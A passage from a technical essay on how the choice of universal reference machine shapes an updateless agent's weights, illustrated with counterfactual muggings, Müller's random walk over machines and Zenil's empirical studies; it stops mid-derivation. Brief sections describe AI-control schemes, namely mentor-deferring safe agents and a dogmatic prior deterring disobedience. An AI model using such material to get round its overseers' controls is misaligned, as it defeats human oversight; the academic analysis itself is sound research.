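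Cohen and colleagues allow all computable environments. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. This is a weaker guarantee than doing as well as possible, and relying on it is only as safe as the mentor's behaviour.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the possibility of a very low reward to make an agent safer. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects that trying something new could gain it little and lose it a lot. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also explore, at random times that become less frequent.

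With the mentors in place, the weight w of the true environment again enters through its logarithm. If γ is the factor by which each successive reward is discounted, the expected number of steps on which the agent yields for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

If L is 1,000 and γ is 0.99, a change of machine that makes the true environment's program 100 bits longer adds about 7 million steps to this limit. The increase grows only in proportion to the number of extra bits. The limit on how far the agent can fall short of its best mentor also contains ln(1/w).

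The safety guarantee is more sensitive to the machine. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, acting on its own, will never be the first to cause an event E, provided that

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. If E takes 20 more bits to describe on another machine and C stays the same, L has to be about a million times larger to give the same protection. The limit on the number of safety interventions then rises by a factor of a million too. A designer who wants to exclude a particular catastrophe therefore needs to know how long its description is on the agent's machine, and has to find mentors who would never cause it.

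## What an updateless agent's choices inherit from the machine

A change of reference machine can reverse AIXI's choices, even though AIXI discards every environment that its observations rule out. An updateless agent discards none, but most of its everyday choices depend on the machine no more than AIXI's do, because in those cases the updateless rule ranks actions exactly as conditioning does. Its choices depend more on the machine when what it does after one observation also changes what happens in worlds where it observes something else.

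### When the updateless rule agrees with conditioning

Suppose that the action an agent takes after observation h has effects only where h occurs, and that utility adds up across worlds. Let P_p(h) be the probability that the agent observes h in world p, and let u(p, h, a) be the utility that results there if it then takes action a. The value of a policy π is

$$W(\pi) = \sum_{h} \sum_{p} w(p)\, P_p(h)\, u(p, h, \pi(h))$$

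The action π(h) appears only in the part of the sum that belongs to h. The agent can therefore choose its action for each observation separately. After h, the best action is the one that maximises

$$\sum_{p} w(p)\, P_p(h)\, u(p, h, a)$$

An agent that conditions on h replaces each weight w(p) with w(p)P_p(h)/Z, where Z is the total of w(p)P_p(h) over all worlds. Its sum for each action is therefore the sum above divided by Z. Since Z is positive and is the same for every action, the actions keep the same ranking.

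Under these assumptions, a blackjack player can ignore the cards she drew in other universes. How she plays a 16 has no effect in the worlds where she holds a 20, so those worlds add the same amount to the value of every option. This responds to critics of the theory who have asked why she should think about those cards.

The result extends to several decisions in a row. AlephNeil (2010) points out in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* that a player who remembers everything can solve such a game by ordinary conditioning, working backwards from the last move. If each move also has its own utility, every state of information becomes a separate problem.

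In all these cases evidence counts in full, because the likelihood P_p(h) multiplies the initial weight. Suppose that under one hypothesis a medicine cures 90 per cent of patients and harms the rest, while under another it cures 10 per cent and harms the rest. Each recovery multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by nine, and each harm divides them by nine. If 900 of the 1,000 patients in a trial recover, the odds rise by a factor of 9^800, or about 2^2,536. Switching between binary lambda calculus and combinatory logic changes the odds by a factor of at most 2^747. If the two hypotheses start with equal odds in one of these languages, the odds after the trial strongly favour the first hypothesis in both languages, and the agent takes the medicine.

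### When another world depends on the choice

AlephNeil names two things that break the agreement. One is a player who forgets, and so may return to the same state of information without knowing it. The other is what he calls "telepathic robots", mechanical processes whose behaviour depends on what the player would do in some state of information, whether or not that state ever arises. An example is a program that runs the player's algorithm on a hypothetical input and acts on the result.

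Let q be a world in which h never occurs but which contains a process of this kind, and let v(q, a) be the utility in q if the agent's policy prescribes a after h. The part of the sum that depends on a is now

$$\sum_{p} w(p)\, P_p(h)\, u(p, h, a) \;+\; \sum_{q} w(q)\, v(q, a)$$

The second sum contains no likelihoods. An agent that conditions on h drops this sum because q gave h a probability of zero, but an updateless agent keeps it, with w(q) at the value the reference machine gave it at the start. No observation can change that value, because in the revised theory McAllister sets out, the agent finds its best map from inputs to outputs without reference to any input.

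The balance between the agent's own world p and q still depends on the machine after the agent has watched a long series of random coin tosses. Each toss halves the probability of the agent's exact history in p, so after 1,000 tosses that history carries only 2^(−1,000) of p's weight. The tosses don't change w(q), but if q responds to that exact history, its program has to contain a record of the 1,000 outcomes. This normally adds about 1,000 bits to the program, which makes w(q) smaller by a factor that roughly cancels the reduction in p.

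### A counterfactual mugging between two computations

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails refuses, since paying brings it nothing. An updateless agent pays, because it uses its weights from before the toss, under which a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950.

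Now replace the coin with two separate computations and count utility in dollars. In world A, a stranger asks the agent for 100. In world B, a program runs the agent's algorithm on the input it would receive in A and gives the agent 10,000 if the algorithm returns "pay". A policy of paying is worth

$$10{,}000\, w(B) - 100\, w(A)$$

The agent pays if A's weight is less than 100 times B's. If the shortest programs for A and B both have 300 bits, the weights are about equal and the agent pays. Suppose that on another machine A still takes 300 bits but B takes 307. A then has 128 times the weight of B. For each unit of weight on A, paying gains 10,000/128, or about 78, and loses 100, so the agent refuses. If B took only six bits more than A, the gain would be about 156 and the agent would pay.

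Seven bits is less than the usual length of one character of text. The two agents have the same memories and the same utility function, and both can be certain that they are in A. An agent that conditions refuses on every machine, so in this case only the updateless agent's choice depends on the machine.

Nobody can compute whether A and B have equal complexity. When people give the two outcomes of a mugging equal weight, they are judging that they know of no reason for either program to be shorter.

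The judgement is safer with a physical coin. If one program contains the laws of physics and takes the result of the toss from its random input, heads and tails each get half of that program's weight. Changing the machine scales both halves equally, whereas it can scale the weights of two separately specified computations differently. The agent would refuse only if the machine gave a second program, with tails built in, about 50 times the weight of the first. The second program would have to be about six bits shorter than the first, even though it contains the same laws and an additional fact.

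### Weights that never fade

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024; UDT stands for updateless decision theory) imagines that Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, each time based on the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay. Under the agent's initial weights, the hundredth week is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent that can afford it keeps paying forever. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega had used a digit of π instead of a coin.

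If Omega's two outcomes are the computations A and B, the agent that uses the first machine has paid $52,000 after ten years, while the agent that uses the second has paid nothing, even though both have seen the same evidence. For a predictor, changing the length of the true hypothesis by seven bits adds at most seven bits to the limit on its total loss. But the updateless agents keep making different choices every week, however much experience they have.

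The machine can also affect how an agent responds to a mugging through worlds that have nothing to do with Omega. Demski's example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward any agent whose policy is to condition on what it sees. Suppose an agent on Earth faces a mugging with a fair coin, and Lizard World's program is 20 bits longer than Earth's. The lizards would have to offer more than about $5.2 billion to make the agent refuse Omega. On a machine where the two worlds have programs of equal length, $5,000 is enough. Overwhelming evidence that the agent is on Earth makes no difference, because the lizards reward the agent's policy, not what it does in front of them.

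Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior controls AIXI by giving weight to a world that is consistent with everything AIXI has observed and in which disobedience leads to hell. For an updateless agent, the hell can be in a world that the agent knows it is not in. If an operator overrides the agent's controls and shows that disobedience is harmless on Earth, the weight of that other world does not change.

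### Stakes measured in bits

Taking logarithms turns the condition for paying into a comparison of lengths:

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{gain in } B}{\text{loss in } A} \;>\; K(B) - K(A)$$

The left side is the stakes ratio in bits, about 6.6 for stakes of 100 to 1. The right side is the number of extra bits that B's program needs, which depends on the machine. If A and B are equally complex on one machine, switching to another makes the agent refuse only if the right side then exceeds the left.

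As a rule of thumb, then, a choice between equally complex worlds is safe from a change of machine only if its stakes ratio, in bits, exceeds the largest disagreement among admissible machines about the difference in length. If the worlds differ in complexity, the gap between the two sides of the formula replaces the stakes ratio. Whether the agent should act only where the admissible machines agree is a separate question.

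Ratios between stakes are usually small when measured in bits. A ratio of a million to one is about 20 bits, and eight billion lives against one is about 33. Even 10^80 to one, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe against a single atom, is only 266 bits. All of these are below 747 bits, the upper bound on the disagreement between binary lambda calculus and combinatory logic.

The 747-bit limit applies to arbitrary pairs of worlds, but changing the language should matter less for similar ones. A and B may share their laws of physics and most of their history. A new language changes the length of the shared part's description by the same amount in both programs, so only the unshared parts can change the difference in length. If that difference changes by ten bits, it can reverse the agent's choice in a mugging at 100 to 1 but not in one at a million to one.

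The choice about the medicine, by contrast, has effects only within the observed worlds, so the agent can use all of the trial's evidence, which favors the medicine's good effects by 2,536 bits. In either language, the hypothesis that the medicine cures most patients leads the other by at least 1,789 bits.

The trial results also perfectly fit the hypothesis that the medicine cures 90 per cent of patients until the trial ends and harms everyone afterwards. This hypothesis's program needs everything in the simpler one's, plus an instruction to change the medicine's effect, so it could dominate only on a machine that makes the change automatic and requires extra code to leave it out. Such a machine would be as contrived as the one with Bigfoot in its language, so no plausible machine reverses the decision to take the medicine.

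A few choices are the same on every universal machine. If paying cost the agent nothing in A, the policy of paying would be worth 10,000 w(B), which is positive whenever B has positive weight. The same is true of any policy that does better in some worlds and worse in none, provided the worlds where it does better have positive weight.

### Could evidence favour one machine?

An agent that is unsure which machine to use could start with a mixture of several. Suppose it trusts machines U and V equally. On U, worlds A and B both have a weight of one unit. On V, A's program is seven bits shorter than on U, so A has 128 units, while B still has one. The agent then finds itself in A and is asked for 100. This outcome has 128 times as much weight on V as on U, so by ordinary conditioning the odds are 128 to 1 that V is the better machine.

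A strictly updateless agent does not use this. In its mixture, A has an average weight of 64.5 and B has a weight of 1, so the agent pays. If it first revised its trust in the machines to 128/129 for V and 1/129 for U, and then applied the updateless rule to the new mixture, A's average weight would be about 127 and the agent would refuse.

An updateless agent has good reason not to make this revision, because its only evidence for V was that it is in A, and it sets that fact aside when it evaluates its policy. Changing machines on this evidence would be a way of updating on which world it is in, and would move the agent back towards acting for the world it sees. Someone who regards the weights as values will not expect observations to bear on them at all. If an updateless agent can have a reason to change machines, it must come from an argument about how to set weights.

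### Does an agent that updates escape?

An agent that conditions avoids this problem in A, where it refuses whichever machine is chosen. For ordinary predictions, its starting point also matters less as it learns.

The dependence returns if such an agent can bind itself in advance. Suppose someone offers to bind it to paying before it knows whether it is in A or B. It accepts if A's current weight is less than 100 times B's. If everything it has observed so far would have been the same in both worlds, each observation has multiplied both weights by the same factor, so their ratio hasn't changed. Even after the agent has observed a million symbols, a seven-bit difference in program length could have reversed its decision.

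Waiting to commit does help with worlds that have already diverged from the agent's own. An agent that learns the basic facts about Earth before it commits gives Lizard World no weight in the decision, whereas one that commits by rewriting itself in its first moment would have to take the lizards into account. Updating therefore removes some of the machine's influence, but the rest remains in the weights the agent has when it commits.

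An agent could also refuse ever to bind itself. Then the choice of machine doesn't affect what it does in the counterfactual mugging, but if the outcome depends on a fair coin, the agent gives up a policy it values at $4,950 before the flip. In choices it can make only once, such as Kosoy's choice between two irreversible actions, an agent that updates still relies on its initial prior.

### Whose weights should the agent start with?

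The updateless rule works with any weights. People who apply it to puzzles usually take the weights from the puzzle, so each outcome of a fair coin gets one half. Demski objects that this skips the hard part, which is explaining how the agent came to have a prior that fits its situation. An agent that has to learn what problem it faces needs a broad prior, but such a prior also includes Lizard World and countless other places that reward odd behaviour on Earth.

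Kosoy made the universal machine explicit in an early formal version of the theory. The agent is a program for an abstract robot, a universal Turing machine with input and output channels. The physical world is another program, drawn at random from the universal prior. A robot program's score is the expected utility of that world given that the robot runs the program. Kosoy left the prior over physical worlds unconditioned because she thought an updateless agent should not update at all. Her previous version had adjusted the prior towards a built-in model of the agent's own mind, and she abandoned it partly for this reason.

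This version needs a utility function that applies to every possible program. Kosoy's example is an agent that values certain patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Someone has to choose how to read a program's output as a grid. Kosoy argued that this choice matters little, because a program can include a translator from one reading to another, which changes its weight by at most a constant factor. But a constant factor can still matter, since a factor of 128 is enough to reverse the agent's choice in the mugging. She later wrote that a good score should depend only weakly on the choice of universal machine, and pointed to a difficulty in achieving this.

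Demski's essay includes a dialogue in which the other speaker suggests giving an updateless AI exactly our own prior. With a broader prior, the speaker argues, the AI would sacrifice people's interests for worlds they do not believe in, and with one that already contained too many facts, it would miss trades they would endorse. Demski replies that people do not know their own prior precisely. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates and an AI could work out which is right. If the AI stayed updateless about that question and gave each candidate half the weight forever, the result could be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. The other speaker agrees that the AI should learn which prior is correct.

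This learning differs from revising trust in U and V. The AI learns a fact about people's beliefs, and nobody has to count its presence in world A as a reason for favouring A.

It is harder to see why an updateless agent would change its own prior. An agent whose weights are based on B taking seven more bits to specify than A refuses to pay, and by those weights it would lose about 22 per unit of A's weight if it switched to paying. An agent that weights A and B equally pays, and by its weights it would lose 9,900 per unit if it switched to refusing. Each agent therefore calculates that it should keep the weights it has. Demski answers that this argument assumes the agent can write down the alternative beliefs in full. Someone can think that a friend's beliefs are more accurate than her own without knowing what they are, and an agent can likewise expect to prefer the weights it would reach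 after more thought.

### What to be updateless about

Demski considers letting an updateless agent learn with a delay. At each time, it would follow the updateless rule with a prior updated on everything it had observed up to some earlier time, and this cutoff would advance without limit. Suppose that in week t the agent uses only what it knew by week t/100. If Omega announces the coin's result in the first week, the agent stops paying in week 100, after handing over about $10,000. Two agents whose machines disagree about the mugging would then differ by no more than that amount, however often Omega came back.

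If Omega tosses a new coin each time, the delayed agent can go on paying, because it has not yet updated on the latest result. Its weights for the new toss are predictions from earlier data, and under the usual conditions the predictions from different machines' exact priors converge. A delay therefore recovers part of the independence from the choice of machine that predictors have. In return, the agent forgoes every payment after week 100 in the heads world. Someone also has to choose the delay, and the agent's choice in a single early mugging depends on the machine as much as before.

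Demski offers this principle to expose the problem, without insisting that rational agents must obey it. The main objection is that any departure from the updateless rule gives the agent a motive to rewrite itself to follow the rule more strictly. Demski replies that nobody has proved a strict follower would want to stay as it is, and that an agent with a broad and ignorant prior might well rewrite itself too.

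Demski also discusses treating the hypotheses as parties that bargain over a policy, with the deal determining their weights. He credits this idea to Scott Garrabrant and a writer known as Diffractor. A fair deal might not give much to Lizard World, because it demands too much of other worlds. A single mugging gives the parties nothing to bargain about, because A only pays and B has nothing to offer in return, so payment would have to be part of a larger agreement. Nobody has yet worked out such a theory in detail.

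Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, start from possibilities the agent has never considered. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against someone who can predict her policy. Each player either swerves or dares the other to swerve. If Alice always dares, a normal predictor foresees this and swerves, and she gets 0. A crazy predictor dares whatever she does, and she loses 10 in the crash. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor dares, both kinds dare and she loses 1. She should therefore swerve if the probability that the predictor is crazy exceeds one tenth.

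Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors until she sees her predictor dare. An open-minded agent then asks what prior it should have given the new possibility at the outset, and follows the policy that is best by that prior. If Alice gives the two kinds of predictor equal weight, she swerves. If she weights them by program length and the crazy predictor takes three more bits to describe, its probability is 1/9 and she still swerves. If it takes four more bits, its probability falls to 1/17 and she dares.

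Those few bits also determine whether others can exploit her. If a normal predictor knows that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can dare to make her think of them. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always avoid such exploitation and also be the best by the agent's revised prior. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior, but leave open which principles should set that prior. They note that an agent's early priors may be arbitrary, and that it should plausibly be able to revisit its commitments if it discovers better principles. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of them adds that such reflection could lead to an objective prior, if there is one.

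In the discussion of Dai's essay *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Kosoy defended her own later theory of agents, which also needs a prior. Dai said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be subjective or arbitrary. Kosoy replied that it clearly is subjective. She expects there to be a right class of priors, in which any two differ by at most a constant factor, but no single correct prior within it, just as there is no single correct universal Turing machine. Agents with a given prior tend to do well in universes drawn from that prior, and no prior is best in every universe.

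Kosoy proposed that an AI serving people should learn the user's prior, starting from an appealing measure of description length, such as expression length in the lambda calculus. She claimed that different reasonable starting measures would lead to similar results. This is plausible to the extent that the user's behaviour reveals the prior, because inferring it is a prediction task in which a few extra bits do limited harm. But people seldom do anything that shows whether they give world A 50 times the weight of world B or 128 times. When their behaviour doesn't settle the matter, the AI falls back on the measure it started with, and both machines in the mugging belong to Kosoy's class. Her claim then holds only if "reasonable" is defined strictly enough to exclude one of them.

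## Attempts to single out one natural machine

Kosoy's claim that reasonable starting measures lead to similar results would be much stronger if someone could say which universal machines are reasonable. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called identifying the "natural" machines the most important open problem on his list, and probably the hardest.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Neth compares a natural machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the order is reversed. Most people feel the contrast between the two. Neth argues that without a principled reason to prefer the natural machine, Solomonoff prediction gives no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros. Several people have tried to justify that preference.

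### Machines that imitate one another

One idea is that contrived machines are hard to imitate. The machine V, which gives world B a one-bit program, can imitate U after reading a single 1. To imitate V, U needs a prefix containing B's 60-bit program and some extra code, perhaps 70 bits in all. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* draws the same contrast with a string of a million random bits, and bases a random walk among machines on it.

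The walk works because a universal machine that has already read part of its input behaves like another machine. Whatever U does with 101 followed by p, some machine does with p alone. Müller feeds coin tosses to a universal machine one bit at a time, and each bit moves the walk to a new machine. If one of the two possible bits would leave a machine that is no longer universal, the walk takes the other. He then asks what share of its time the walk spends at each machine in the long run. The shares μ would have to add up to 1 and satisfy

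$$\mu(U) = \sum_{V} \mu(V)\, P_V(U)$$

where P_V(U) is the probability of moving from V to U in one step. Shares with these properties form a stationary distribution. They would not depend on where the walk started, so the weight of an object could be its average weight over all machines, with each machine counted by its share. Nobody would have to choose a reference machine.

A case with only two machines, U and V, shows the appeal. Suppose the walk always moves from V to U at the next step, but moves from U to V with a probability of only 2^(−70). V's share is then about 2^(−70). World B gets a weight of about 2^(−60) from U and 2^(−71) from V, so its one-bit program on V raises its weight by only about one part in 2,000.

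### Why the walk never settles

Müller proves that the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. His proof uses a machine M₁ that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If a block is all zeros, M₁ runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the input. Otherwise it goes on to the next block. M₂ is what M₁ becomes after one block that isn't all zeros, M₃ is what it becomes after two, and so on. All these machines are universal, because each runs the ordinary machine if its first block is all zeros.

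But a block of i random bits is all zeros with a probability of only 2^(−i). The probability that this never happens is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} \left(1 - 2^{-i}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{7}{8} \cdots \approx 0.29$$

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has about a 29 per cent chance of drifting through M₂, M₃ and their successors for ever. Since the walk can reach M₁ from every universal machine, it eventually leaves each machine for good. The long-run share of each machine is zero, so the shares can't add up to 1. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus, because it mostly turns into slightly altered copies of itself.

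Banning such viruses would not help, because Müller has another proof that does not involve them. It uses computable rules that permute the output strings, such as one that flips every bit. If machine C imitates D after some prefix, then C with permuted outputs imitates D with permuted outputs after the same prefix. Permuting the outputs therefore leaves the structure of the walk unchanged, so any stationary distribution would give a string and its permuted version equal weight. Suitable permutations can carry a string to infinitely many others. These would all need the same weight, which could only be zero. An agent that tries to weight all computations equally has the same problem.

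### Smaller sets, and a box of gas

Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. Müller's example uses a short string of bits, called the reset word, and an ordinary universal machine, called the home machine. Every machine in the set stops its current computation when the reset word appears in its input, and runs the home machine on the input that follows. If the reset word has ten bits, the walk always has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of being at the home machine ten steps later, so it can't drift away from that machine for good.

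Averaging over such a set can remove the quirks of individual machines. If every machine in the set has a counterpart there that flips all its output bits, then 10111 and 01000 get the same weight, even though a single machine might favour one of them. But someone had to choose the reset word and the home machine. Müller also proves that no set of this kind is uniquely natural, because permuting the outputs of all its machines produces another set that works equally well but assigns the weights to the permuted strings.

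Müller gives this result a physical meaning. To measure the complexity of the exact state of a gas in a box, a physicist must first write the state as a string. She might list the positions before or after the velocities, and she could use different data formats. Any two such encodings differ by a computable permutation, so switching between them only renames the states. He concludes that this ambiguity must defeat every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine.

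His theorems cover the random walk, and he argues for the wider conclusion by analogy. The analogy treats all renamings alike, but some are much longer than others. Listing velocities before positions takes a line of code, while a renaming that swaps one particular complex state with a simple one has to contain a description of the complex state. One could reply by accepting only short renamings, which would leave the order of very simple and very complex states mostly intact. However, the length of a renaming depends on the language it is written in, so this reply needs a reference machine too.

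### Changing the rule of the walk

Participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, tried to save the idea. They noticed that Müller's walk penalises machines that are hard to imitate, but not machines that are bad at imitating others. Some natural changes to the transition probabilities correct this and defeat the virus.

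A draft from the workshop then proved a more general negative result. If a rule gives every possible imitation a positive probability and treats machines with permuted outputs alike, the resulting walk has no stationary distribution and is not even guaranteed to return to its starting point.

A rule can succeed by favouring one machine, U, but choosing U then amounts to choosing the reference machine. For example, if the walk has a 50 per cent chance of jumping to U at every step, it spends at least half of its time there in the long run, and every other machine's share depends on how many bits U needs to reach it.

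One participant in the discussion tried to rank machines instead of assigning them probabilities. For each pair of machines, he added the lengths of the shortest interpreters for running each machine on the other and called the sum n. A machine's score is the total of 2^(−n) over all its pairings. Every machine has a finite score, but the scores of all machines add up to infinity. He found that a machine can score very highly by having short interpreters to and from many variants of itself, so the score doesn't measure how well a machine expresses anything else.

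### The smallest machine

Another proposal is to take the smallest universal machine, because a tiny machine has no room for a built-in bias toward a particular hypothesis, such as the existence of Bigfoot. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) cites a universal machine from 1962 with seven states and four symbols, whose table of rules has 28 entries. Researchers have since found one with six states and four symbols, which has 24 entries, and one with 15 states and two symbols, which has 30. Writing out any of these tables takes fewer than 200 bits.

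Which of them is smallest depends on what one counts. The six-state machine has the fewest entries and states, but the 15-state machine has the fewest symbols. More importantly, the universal prior depends on the length of programs, and a small table doesn't make programs short. The 1962 machine imitates a tag system, which repeatedly deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end. A programmer has to translate the program and its data into that form, which can make them much longer.

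Binary lambda calculus is a better candidate, because many common programs are short in it. But the 232-bit length of its universal machine is measured in binary lambda calculus itself, and a universal machine can easily be short in its own language. Müller describes a universal machine that restarts if it reads a 0 and becomes some other universal machine if it reads a 1. This machine needs only one bit to imitate itself, even if the other machine is the one with Bigfoot built in. A fair comparison between languages needs an outside standard, which has to be another language.

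In practice, a preference for compact machines rules out the worst cases, such as the Bigfoot machine, which would take a long program to describe in any familiar language. It is much less effective against small biases, because a designer can favour one world by seven bits with very little extra code. Seven bits are enough to reverse the agent's choice in the mugging at 100 to 1.

### What small machines print

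Hector Zenil and his collaborators studied the question by running large numbers of small machines and counting their outputs. If machines of different kinds print the same strings most often, the choice between them may matter less than it could in theory.

In *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), Delahaye and Zenil compared Turing machines with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change by the same local rule, by counting how often each four-bit string occurred in their outputs. The two sets of frequencies were strongly correlated, although some strings ranked differently. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the design of the early experiments, which used a class of 4,096 Turing machines. *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2009) added 2,000 tag systems, drawn at random from a class of 50,625,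 and also compared the machines' outputs with data from the physical world.

Soler-Toscano and Zenil (2015) later used far more machines in *A Computable Measure of Algorithmic Probability by Finite Approximations*. They drew on a survey of two-symbol machines with up to five states. There are about 27 trillion such machines with exactly five states. Each machine starts on a blank tape, and the survey ran the five-state machines for at most 500 steps, by which time almost all that ever halt should have halted. Together, the surveyed machines print all but two of the 4,096 12-bit strings.

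*A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) draws the strongest conclusion from this programme. It suggests that models of computation whose outputs quickly agree are far more common than models designed to disagree, so the choice of model may matter little in practice as long as it is "natural".

The agreement is evidence that people who build simple machines without trying to favour particular strings tend to get similar results, but it doesn't define a natural machine. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017) describes behaviour as natural if nobody has introduced it artificially to make the distribution look different. This criterion depends on the designer's purpose, and a designer with a different purpose could build the same machine. Saying that one type of model is more common than another also requires a measure over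 models, and Müller showed that the most obvious way of finding one fails. An earlier paper from the same programme, *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011), was more cautious and left open how far the results would hold in a different formalism.

Another problem is that the experiments mostly compare the order in which machines rank strings, while an updateless agent needs the odds to make decisions. Soler-Toscano and Zenil turned their data into weights in two ways. One counts only the five-state machines that halt. The other treats every machine with up to five states as a program and gives less weight to those with more states. The two rankings agree almost perfectly, but the odds of the string 0 against the string 000 are about 7 to 1 by the first method and 100 to 1 by the second. If worlds A and B had those odds, an agent facing a mugging with stakes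 of 50 to 1 would pay under one set of weights and refuse under the other, even though both sets come from the same machines and rank the two strings in the same order.

### Short interpreters in both directions

One test requires that a candidate machine and a standard machine each have a short interpreter for the other, which excludes the machine behind the indifference prior. The test grew out of a suggestion in a 2005 book by Hutter, who asked only for a short interpreter for the candidate on the standard machine. Leike and Hutter added the reverse requirement, but they concede that the test only replaces the choice of a universal machine with the choice of a standard one.

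Looking for a group of machines that all have short interpreters for one another does not settle the choice of machine, as Müller's permutations show. Given any such group, flipping every output bit at the places where B's history differs from that of the simplest world exchanges the two worlds. The new machines can imitate one another with exactly the same prefixes as before, so their interpreters are just as short. But on each new machine, B has the short program that the simplest world had on the old one.

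It is also hard to decide how short the interpreters must be. Suppose binary lambda calculus is the standard and the limit is 700 bits in each direction. Combinatory logic passes, since its known interpreters take 130 and 617 bits. A version of V built on binary lambda calculus also passes, since it needs one bit in one direction and perhaps a hundred in the other. With the interpreters now known, any limit low enough to exclude V would also exclude combinatory logic, which nobody considers contrived.

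Hutter's 2009 paper proposes a more modest programme. Researchers would define several classes of universal machines, each by a desirable property, and show that at least one machine belongs to all of them. This would prove the properties compatible, but many machines might have them all, and two of these could still differ by seven bits on A and B.

### Putting knowledge into the machine

Solomonoff eventually stopped regarding the choice of machine as a defect. According to Özkural's *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Solomonoff found an objective universal machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. He thought the machine should express what the reasoner already knows, so some subjectivity was desirable and necessary. Similarly, a physicist's language has short names for electrons and fields because physicists have learned that these concepts are useful, and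 it would be odd for her to discard them before predicting the next experiment.

Rathmanner and Hutter reach a similar result without changing the machine. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), they suggest putting existing knowledge y, which they imagine containing all of science, before the new data x. A predictor that has already processed y has usually made most of the errors that a bad choice of machine would cause, so the choice hardly affects its predictions for x. This doesn't help an updateless agent, because it requires conditioning on y.

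Özkural proposes using the universe itself as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it, so no abstract machine is needed. This standard is attractive for people who agree on which universe they live in, but an updateless agent also gives weight to universes with other laws of physics, where different computers would be small. Finding itself in our universe is an observation, so the agent can't use that as a reason to prefer our universe's standard.

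### An agreed machine and a personal store

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (September 2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, separate what people share from what each of them knows. They give the reference machine U an extra input tape, which holds a store of information q. Programs can look things up in q, so an object counts as simple if a short program can find it there or use q to compute it. The text of *Hamlet* normally takes a long program, but someone who has a copy needs only a short instruction to fetch it.

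People would agree on U as a Schelling point, an option that each person picks because they expect everyone else to pick it. Anyone who prefers another language would put an interpreter for it in their own store. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a predictor with store q can do much worse than a rival only if the rival's code contains information about the data that q lacks.

The store makes the choice of U less important, but the choice of store can affect the weights as much as the choice of U did. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any finite store can be built into another universal machine, so choosing q is a way of choosing a machine. Even the order of the store's contents can matter. If the store lists several machines and a program selects one by its number, the code in their paper uses one bit for the first machine and nine for the sixteenth. That eight-bit difference is enough to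 reverse the agent's choice in the mugging.

Ebtekar and colleagues' guarantee also covers only logarithmic loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge. They acknowledge that many real settings require committing to an action. If the score is the number of wrong guesses, their predictor is wrong every time on some sequence, even though at least one of two fixed strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time.

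### Choosing before any observation

A store might seem to suit an updateless agent, because it can hold information without ruling out any world. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a long run of zeros. If a predictor reads the zeros as data, the probability it gives to a 1 next approaches zero as the run grows. If the zeros are in the store and the predictor starts afresh, that probability stays above a fixed positive number, however long the run is.

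But information in the store still changes the weights. If the agent finds itself in world A and records what it sees, programs for A can copy from the record. Programs for B can copy some of it too, since B has to feed the agent's algorithm the same input. If the record shortens A's program by seven bits more than it shortens B's, the agent stops paying in the mugging. The agent is then updating on which world it is in, as it does when it revises its trust in U and V.

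To avoid this, the agent would have to fix its store before observing anything. The store would then contain no knowledge of the world, and all the weights would come from U. Agents would also have no basis for agreeing on U, because a Schelling point depends on common knowledge, which people acquire by living in the same world. An agent that hasn't observed anything has no reason to expect others to choose binary lambda calculus over a language in which B has a one-bit program.

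A designer could fill the store before switching the agent on. The agent would then be updateless about everything it observes afterwards, while its weights would reflect what the designer had learned by then. This works if the designer wants the agent to act on the designer's own view of the world. But it doesn't single out one machine, since two designers with different stores could build agents that make opposite choices in the mugging.

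## Treating the weights as part of the agent's values

Two designers who start from different reference machines can build agents that make opposite choices, and nobody has found an argument that would require either designer to adopt the other's machine. Wei Dai and several later writers concluded that no such argument is needed. If the weights express how much an agent cares about each world, they need no more justification than a person needs for caring more about her own children than about a stranger's.

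### How weights and utilities trade places

The updateless rule multiplies each world's weight by a utility, and only the product affects the choice. Take any positive number f(p) for each program p, multiply the program's weight by it, and divide all the utilities in that program by the same number:

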